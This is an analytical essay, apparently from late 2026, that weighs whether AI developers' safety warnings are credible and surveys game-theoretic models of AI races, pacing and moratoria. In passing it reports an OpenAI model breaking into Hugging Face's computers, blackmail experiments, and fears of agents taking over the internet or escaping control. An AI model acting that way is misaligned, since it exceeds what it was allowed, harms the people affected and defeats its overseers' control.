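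Other warnings cannot be confirmed by experiment. In September, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade above 10%, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Hubinger may still have good reasons for that number.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but less of it as the interests of speaker and listener move apart. A pilot will believe a passenger who says the wing is on fire because both want to land safely, but a house buyer has less reason to believe an estate agent who mentions a rival offer. A developer's warning falls between these cases because its staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but the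 company might gain from the warning in the meantime.

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive to take insincerely. Suppose that delaying a model costs a developer $4 billion. The developer will delay if it expects the model to cause accidents costing it $10 billion, but not if it expects only $1 billion in losses, so observers can infer from a delay that it is worried. But if a reputation for caution would also raise the developer's market value by $5 billion, it will delay even if it isn't worried, and observers can't tell from the delay whether it is.

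### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. David Sacks, who phoned Trump on the morning Trump cancelled the May order, has accused Anthropic of it since October 2025 (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He argued in November 2026, in remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that big developers can afford the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals, but that the rules wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

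Suppose every developer had to buy a $50 million audit. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so the audit would cost it about 0.3% of six months' revenue. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of that revenue on the audit.

Malone News compares the AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it got their meat back into European markets. When Congress tightened inspection in 1906, the packers kept taxpayers paying for the inspectors, and their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. But Americans also got inspected meat, so a rule can suit the largest companies and still protect the public.

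Critics also doubt the independence of the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives the firm an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy. These concerns are a good argument for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that evaluation is unnecessary.

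On 13 September Sacks proposed a test of the companies' sincerity, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Amodei and Altman led the field, so they could slow down without anybody's permission. If they did, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, the public would know that they were after regulatory capture or votes. But Sacks also argued that slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face breach, because a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous liability. Together, these arguments leave a developer almost no way to prove it is sincere. In November Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, although both companies had by then delayed some of their work.

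### Marketing and diversion

The second suspicion is that alarming claims attract customers and investors. Jones (2025) observed in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that Anthropic's disclosures about blackmail experiments and Chinese hackers had improved its reputation. The hackers' choice of Claude over Chinese models also advertised how good Claude was. In September 2026, ABC News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* that the two companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital before going public.

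Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and NPR puts the total raised, including private sales, at more than $107 billion. Eleven days later Amodei published a second, more demanding essay, which doesn't fit the idea that the warnings were only meant to sell the shares. But the founders still gain if caution appeals to investors. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI has not yet gone public.

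Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. This warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks broadly in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. The AP story, which ABC News carried, also lists mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres among the subjects that companies would rather avoid.

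Warnings could have the effect Shoker describes even if they are all true and sincere, since Congress can hold only so many hearings. But diversion is a poor explanation of Anthropic's motives. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports that it refused to drop its limits on either, although it risked losing a $200 million contract. It has also made hacking incidents central to its case for regulation. The theory is more plausible for data centres, since every developer needs them.

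### The companies' defence

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. In 2023, the year Anthropic launched its first Claude model, Amodei asked a Senate committee for controls on AI development and a system of testing and auditing, as The American Conservative acknowledges. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers Amodei mostly honest, partly because he wanted regulation long before he had the power to influence it. These early calls make it unlikely that Anthropic invented its concerns for the share sale. They are weaker evidence that it was not seeking regulatory capture, because a young company that expects to be among the leaders can also expect to benefit from rules that keep others out.

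The companies also point to what they have given up. OpenAI's spokesperson cited its pause in training, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and delayed its next model. It is hard to say how much these decisions cost. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, so keeping one model back can't have hurt it badly, and a delay in training costs nothing until the next model would have gone on sale. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence. The contract was worth little more than 1% of those six months' revenue, but Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, which few investors would have seen as good publicity.

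Some scientists who don't sell AI give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. They can't see most of what developers see in the companies' internal models, so their agreement supports the general worry more than any claim about a particular system. Other experts disagree, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

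Developers' employees know the systems better. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's listing was likely to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so its staff have a strong financial reason to hope these colleagues are wrong.

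### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), bringing their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. These are records for both companies but not unusual in the industry, since Google regularly spends more than $3 million in a single quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

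Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but usually not which side it took. OpenAI, for example, lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Sacks thinks developers want this protection so they can form a cartel, but they might also need it to coordinate safety measures or a slowdown, and the filing is consistent with both explanations.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the two main networks of campaign groups want different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and donors, and *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports how much they raised.

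| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, about half |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

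Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress and lost to a Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. If the leading developers were jointly trying to capture the regulators, it would be strange for OpenAI's president and Anthropic to finance opposite sides of the most expensive fight over AI regulation. Anthropic might still want regulation for selfish reasons, but its main rival evidently disagrees about what is profitable.

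*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred recipients from spending its gifts on elections. The condition may have little effect, because money for other purposes lets an organisation spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has no affiliation with Leading the Future, and that Altman said in June he planned no political donations. But Brockman runs OpenAI with Altman, so voters can reasonably treat Brockman's donations as a sign of what the company's leaders wanted.

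*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he didn't plan to give the network another $25 million. He called it a distraction and didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Both networks' budgets look small next to what the industry gave the president. The executives who met Trump in September had together donated more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects, according to a Public Citizen analysis in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Trump said after the meeting that the industry should police itself. He had already opposed new rules before it, so the donations needn't explain his position, but they make it harder to believe that the industry as a whole was pleading for regulation.

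### Would the rules bind the companies that want them?

A company gives up little by supporting a rule it already follows. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major developer that publicly backed California's SB 53, which requires transparency and protects whistleblowers. OpenAI said after the bill had passed that it could accept the law, according to The Decoder. Anthropic already published much of what the law demanded, and Zvi judged in *AI #173* that the duties in the company's June 2026 policy proposals were unambitious. Jack Clark of Anthropic wanted thresholds that would exempt start-ups, which answers part of Sacks's objection about fixed costs. Those thresholds wouldn't help a company just large enough to fall under the rules.

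Amodei's November proposals go much further, because they would let regulators stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. An audit fee is hardest on small companies, but the proposed wait before using a new model to build its successor would probably be hardest on the leader, which has the best model and would gain most from using it. A company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to propose such a wait. But if Charlie Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying for a much weaker bill is accurate, the company has asked in private for milder rules than it proposes in public.

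Anthropic's positions have at least hurt it politically, which few companies would choose to risk a year before asking investors for $100 billion. In 2025 it lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Albergotti (2025) found in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that this had angered White House staff.

The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June 2026 led executives at other companies who had supported Trump's promise to deregulate AI to want formal rules instead. Some told Politico that his improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). According to Malone News, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in September and endorsed four California bills.

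These later appeals are weaker evidence of fear than the earlier ones. After June, a company that thought its models were safe might still want a law, because published criteria would protect it from sudden government directives. Anthropic's position changed less than OpenAI's, since Amodei had already argued before the directive that the government should have the power to block models. OpenAI's change could reflect the Hugging Face breach, the events of June or the unpopularity of its president's donations.

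### Outside reviews of capability claims

Many people couldn't test Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* relayed the complaint that the company was promoting a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. According to Tom's Hardware, the security firm AISLE found that openly available models could detect many of the same flaws as Mythos.

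In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. It separated finding software flaws from exploiting them, which means writing attacks that use them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, a real and large jump, but its advantage in finding them was unclear. Participants in Project Glasswing had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also spent much more on looking, and the public figures don't show how many they would have found with an older model.

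AISLE's result fits this, because it concerned detecting flaws, where Epoch was also unsure of the gain. Britain's AI Security Institute had direct access to the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic was therefore right that the model could attack software unusually well, but outsiders could not fully confirm its claims about finding flaws.

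The attack that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November was easier to examine because the company published the papers and proofs. It concerns lattice-based cryptography, which protects data with problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break older encryption. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method faster than known attacks on some of these problems, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security, but that it had become less confident in one family of lattices over the long term and more confident in another.

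A group of 21 independent cryptographers agreed that, at the key sizes in the two American standards concerned, the new attack would need far more computing power than the best existing attacks, which are themselves impractical (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Researchers told NPR that the necessary machine would require more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The group still expects people to improve the attack soon (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*), and it recommended that standards bodies approve more varied alternatives.

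In this case Anthropic described the danger much as the reviewers did. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that Anthropic published computer-checked versions of the main claims. The reviewers checked the mathematics, but the model that produced it remains inside the company, so outsiders can't repeat the search to see how much human help it needed or how many other systems the model tried to break.

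### What doubt does to a true warning

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's next model is dangerous. If it is, she expects the developer to issue a warning 90% of the time. If it isn't, she expects a warning only 10% of the time. When the warning comes, her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

A second official suspects that the developer would give the same warning about 60% of harmless models, rather than 10%, to impress investors or burden its rivals. Given the warning, she should put the chance that the model is dangerous at only 27%. She has much less reason to act than the first official, though the model may be just as dangerous and the developer just as honest in both cases.

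Something like this may have happened with the lattice papers. The weekend before they came out, rumours suggested that AI had broken the encryption banks and cryptocurrencies rely on. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that, before the papers were published, one cryptocurrency executive called the subject a "nothingburger" that had scared people for no reason, and used the word again afterwards. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considered the research very significant but criticised Anthropic for letting fear spread unchecked. Anthropic's statement had been careful, so some of the critics were blaming the company for other people's exaggerations.

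Two days later the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to strengthen their encryption, and described new discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA and two other federal offices also said there was no immediate and widespread danger. Zvi explains in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the warnings came from unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that are separate from the lattice papers. Anyone who had concluded on Monday that the companies were raising false alarms had a reason to ignore a more important warning on Wednesday.

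Outsiders can't check the unpublished findings, but they have more reason to believe them than to believe a chief executive's essay. The agency received the details, and it doesn't profit from Anthropic's share price. Google and Mozilla also announced that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption method, which takes a lot of work that they would be unlikely to do just to give a competitor publicity. Agreement among people with different interests lowers the chance that the same warning would have appeared if it were false, and the result of the official's calculation depends on that chance.

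For the same reason, a developer's report about its own accident is more believable than a warning about the industry. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's computers, it invited lawsuits and investigations, and Hugging Face could have contradicted any invented details. A prediction is also more informative if it can be proved wrong. Amodei's warning about agents able to take over the internet has a deadline of September 2027, although showing that agents can do this will be much easier than showing that they can't.

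## Do rivals slow down when they can see one another's capabilities?

In mathematical models of AI races, seeing one another's capabilities can lead rivals either to slow down or to cut safety, depending mostly on what they can do afterward. If each side makes a single choice and the winner takes the prize, both cut safety when they learn that a rival is close. If they keep making choices and can respond to each other, both may keep to a slower pace because neither can speed up unnoticed. Nobody has tested these models on real developers, so they are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting what companies will do.

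### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

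A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is high, dropping them seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

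Suppose two developers, Larch and Alder, compete with e = 1 and µ = 2. Larch's capability is 1.5 and Alder's is 1.2, and both know both figures. Alder would give up all its safety to win, which would bring its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, Larch must keep its safety at 0.3 or below, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If each knew only its own capability, Larch would choose a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

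But suppose Larch's capability is 1.2 and Alder's is only 0.1. If both know this, Larch can be completely safe and still win. If Larch doesn't know how weak Alder is, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

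| Enmity (e) | Importance of ability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With enmity at 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities is safer until µ reaches about 1.67, and private knowledge is safer above that. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, but it can then win only if the other team is weak too, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, which remains fairly common.

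Complete ignorance is safest because a team that has no idea where it stands gains little by cutting safety, and would bear the extra risk even if it would have won without doing so. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this level of ignorance, since nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Developers now test their models constantly, so the practical choice is whether each knows only its own capabilities or also its rivals'.

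Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine one way to lower it, an agreement by all the firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that the firms value 60% as much as having the money themselves, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the close race between Larch and Alder, this would raise Larch's safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the agreement after learning one another's capabilities. Making the winner pay would be difficult, since by then it might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

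### When small leads decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and apply it to states. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness", m, and give a state that leads by k points the following chance of winning:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.

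A rival with a lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time at m = 2 and 95% at m = 6. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. As m approaches zero, nobody cuts safety under either condition, because doing so hardly affects who wins.

Rivals who know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from a small advantage, so they cut precautions to get one. When luck plays a larger part in the race, a small advantage is worth less, and both rivals quickly restore their precautions. A state that knows only its own capability responds more slowly. If it believes it is weak, it keeps taking risks, and the added luck means it sometimes wins.

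Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, the Soviet lead was small and public. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made a delayed American programme a priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

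These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations. The model also implies that proof of hundreds of Soviet missiles would have persuaded the Americans to stop, which is doubtful. They might have built even more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and becomes dangerous near the end. The leading American developers would be in the dangerous situation if a lead of a few months decided the outcome. So far it hasn't, since companies that fell behind have stayed in business and often caught up.

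In a variant of the basic model, the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own precautions protect it only partly. This variant probably describes AI better, since a developer in second place still trains and uses dangerous systems.

### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

Neither of these models lets a team change its mind after seeing what its rival does, but Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) does. Prompted by Amodei's call for pacing, they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

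At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). One unit of capability is the progress a firm makes in a year of racing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' preparedness, rises by g units a year, where g is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster's yearly rate is called the hazard. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

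Suppose both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes. With future profits discounted at a rate r, and measured in years of current profit, the two paths are worth:

- pacing: 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]
- racing: 1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)]

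Pacing therefore pays at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.4 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 4% under pacing, so the firms would accept a hazard λ of up to 6% a year for the extra growth.

At that hazard, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 45%. Firms facing a slightly lower hazard would still prefer to race, because the calculation includes only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. The cutoff also rises with the profits at stake, and would be 30% if racing made profits grow at 50% a year. Frontier developers' revenues have recently grown faster than that, though no company can sustain such growth forever.

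The firms may both race even when each would prefer that both pace. If they can see each other's progress immediately, pacing is an equilibrium at hazards above the same 6% cutoff, because each can threaten to race if the other does. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 18% a year when α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

Suppose Larch is a year ahead of Alder, and Alder will race whatever happens. If Larch stays at the threshold for a year, it gives up 0.6 units of capability, which lowers all its later profits by about 16%, but it avoids a year of danger. At a hazard of 18%, that year would carry about a 16% chance of disaster, so Larch would break even. At any lower hazard, it does better to keep racing.

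| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 6% to 18% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 18% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

Between 6% and 18%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A public commitment could help, even without a penalty, if it changed what each firm expected the other to do.

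In this model, evidence about danger has a different effect from evidence about capability. The firms are assumed to know the hazard already, but if they believed it was 4% and a published test convinced them it was 10%, pacing would become possible even though neither firm's capability had changed. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.7 would halve the lower cutoff to 3%.

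Pacing becomes harder to start once the firms are far above the threshold, because they would have to pause while safety caught up. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 20%, two tied firms would accept a pause of up to about 1.9 years. If safety needed longer, they would rather keep racing, even though they would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold.

### Progress that rivals can't see

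Firms can't see each other's internal models immediately, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where a firm deploys a capability a fixed time after developing it, and its rival first sees the capability at deployment.

Suppose Larch and Alder have agreed to pace, and Larch secretly starts racing. Alder finds out when Larch deploys the result, and its own response takes just as long to reach the market. During that lag, Larch's products improve at full speed while Alder's improve at the agreed pace. In the example, Larch's profits grow at 22% a year during this period instead of 4%. After Alder responds, Larch keeps a permanent lead of 0.6 units for each year of lag. A longer lag increases what Larch gains by cheating, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

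Using their formula with the same numbers and a discount rate of 20%, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6% | None |
| 7% | About 6 months |
| 8% | About 13 months |
| 10% | About 2 years and 3 months |
| 18% or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is well above the lower cutoff, firms can tolerate quite a long lag in seeing each other's capabilities, because racing is also dangerous for the firm that cheats. Near the cutoff, even a few months of secrecy can make pacing impossible. Below it, both firms prefer to race, so even perfect transparency wouldn't help.

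These lags are probably too long for AI. In the model, a capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. But the Hugging Face breach involved an internal AI model, and a developer can use such a model to speed up its own research. Both facts make secret racing more harmful than the table suggests.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals may speed up when a developer reveals a shift towards internal research, but Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion suggests that this reaction can be useful. If the rivals have agreed to limit their pace, the expectation that they will speed up deters the shift. Without such an agreement, the disclosure may just intensify the race.

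### When stopping is permanent

Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers firms that can stop development but never restart it. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, they don't race forever once the risk outweighs the gain from further progress. A firm can safely stop because it knows its rival will notice and stop too.

The longer Alder takes to notice, the more ground Larch loses and the longer it remains exposed to the danger Alder creates. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster. In one example, however, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for that to happen, if the model's rates are read as yearly. Disaster in that example has a 63% chance of happening within a year, which gives both firms a strong reason to stop.

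Distrust causes more trouble. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. With the same extreme hazard, the effect of the average detection delay is:

- If the delay is longer than about 2.3 years, both firms can agree to stop on the same day, although racing is also an equilibrium.
- If it is between 2.3 years and about 7 months, rational firms race until disaster.
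- If it is shorter than 7 months, a rational firm gains by stopping first.

A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain day but distrusts its rival is tempted to continue until it sees that the rival has stopped. Better monitoring makes waiting more attractive, because confirmation arrives sooner. Once monitoring is fast enough, the firm no longer needs an agreed date, since a rational rival will stop almost immediately after it does. Improvements in transparency that fall short of this could therefore destroy an agreement that worked without them.

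This result depends on an unusual combination of extreme danger and deep distrust, and on a firm being unable to restart. Most pauses in training would be easy to reverse, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* fits them better, while *Racing to Ruin* better fits an agreement to dismantle data centres or destroy chips.

### Would two countries agree to a moratorium?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that any country that stopped would let its rival win. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this argument by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, but only because of this definition, which leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the country itself.

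Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include that harm and get a different answer. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a country that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms both countries by C. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, this harm can be much worse than losing the race.

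Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little technological uncertainty. Their formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If a government thought losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, it could therefore join a moratorium out of self-interest, but only if it trusted the other side. If it thought losing control would be ten times as bad, it wouldn't need that trust.

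A gap between the countries makes agreement harder. If C is 2 and one country leads by 0.2, on a scale where complete safety sets a country back by 1, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a disaster. The laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. The laggard wins about 38% of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is nearly 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

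Greater technological uncertainty makes a moratorium easier. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula it works like luck. More of it makes a small lead matter less, so a country gains less by racing. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two cutoffs for evenly matched countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

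The model doesn't include uncertainty about who leads, since both countries know the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture, citing *Racing to the Precipice*, that more uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases. Their own example gives this some support. When C is 2, two countries that believe they are level can agree to pause, but discovering that one leads by 0.2 would give the other a reason to race. However, American uncertainty about the gap during Khrushchev's bluff led to a build-up of missiles, so it would be risky to rely on uncertainty to prevent a race.

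They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Most of their evidence comes from open letters, polls and new government institutes from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The evidence from late 2026 is more mixed, since several developers asked for limits while Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The outcome in the model depends on how damaging the governments themselves think a disaster would be, so alarm among researchers and voters helps only if it persuades those governments.

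### Which model fits which race?

In most of these models a disaster harms everyone, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) assumes that it harms only those who took risks. Firms in the paper's simulations compete over many rounds and tend to copy the more successful ones. If ignoring safety makes a firm 50% faster in a short race, unsafe development spreads even when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, although society would be better off with safe development.

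In this model, others may discover that a firm has ignored safety, and then nobody buys its current products. This is a poor deterrent in a short race. In the paper's example, the market is worth 4 in each round and the final prize is worth an average of 100 per round, so an exposed firm loses little if it still wins. In a much longer race, current sales matter more than the final prize, so exposure becomes a serious threat.

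An experiment suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the risk itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

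Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But seeing a rival choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds that a player would do so in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their preregistered predictions failed, so other researchers should repeat the experiment. All players could see their rivals' moves, so the experiment can't show whether visibility made people more or less careful overall. It does suggest that visibility can spread either caution or recklessness, depending on how the players begin.

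| Model or experiment | What rivals can do | Whom a disaster harms | Effect of seeing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Choose safety once | Everyone | More danger in close races, less in lopsided ones |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Choose safety once | Everyone | More danger only if small leads are decisive |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Change speed at any time | Everyone | Makes pacing easier to sustain |
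| *Racing to Ruin* | Stop permanently | Everyone | Usually helps, but can hurt when trust is limited |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race once | Everyone | Not compared, since both know the gap |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Copy successful firms | Those who took risks | Exposure deters corner-cutting mainly in long races |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Choose again each round | Those who took risks | Players tend to follow a rival's lead |

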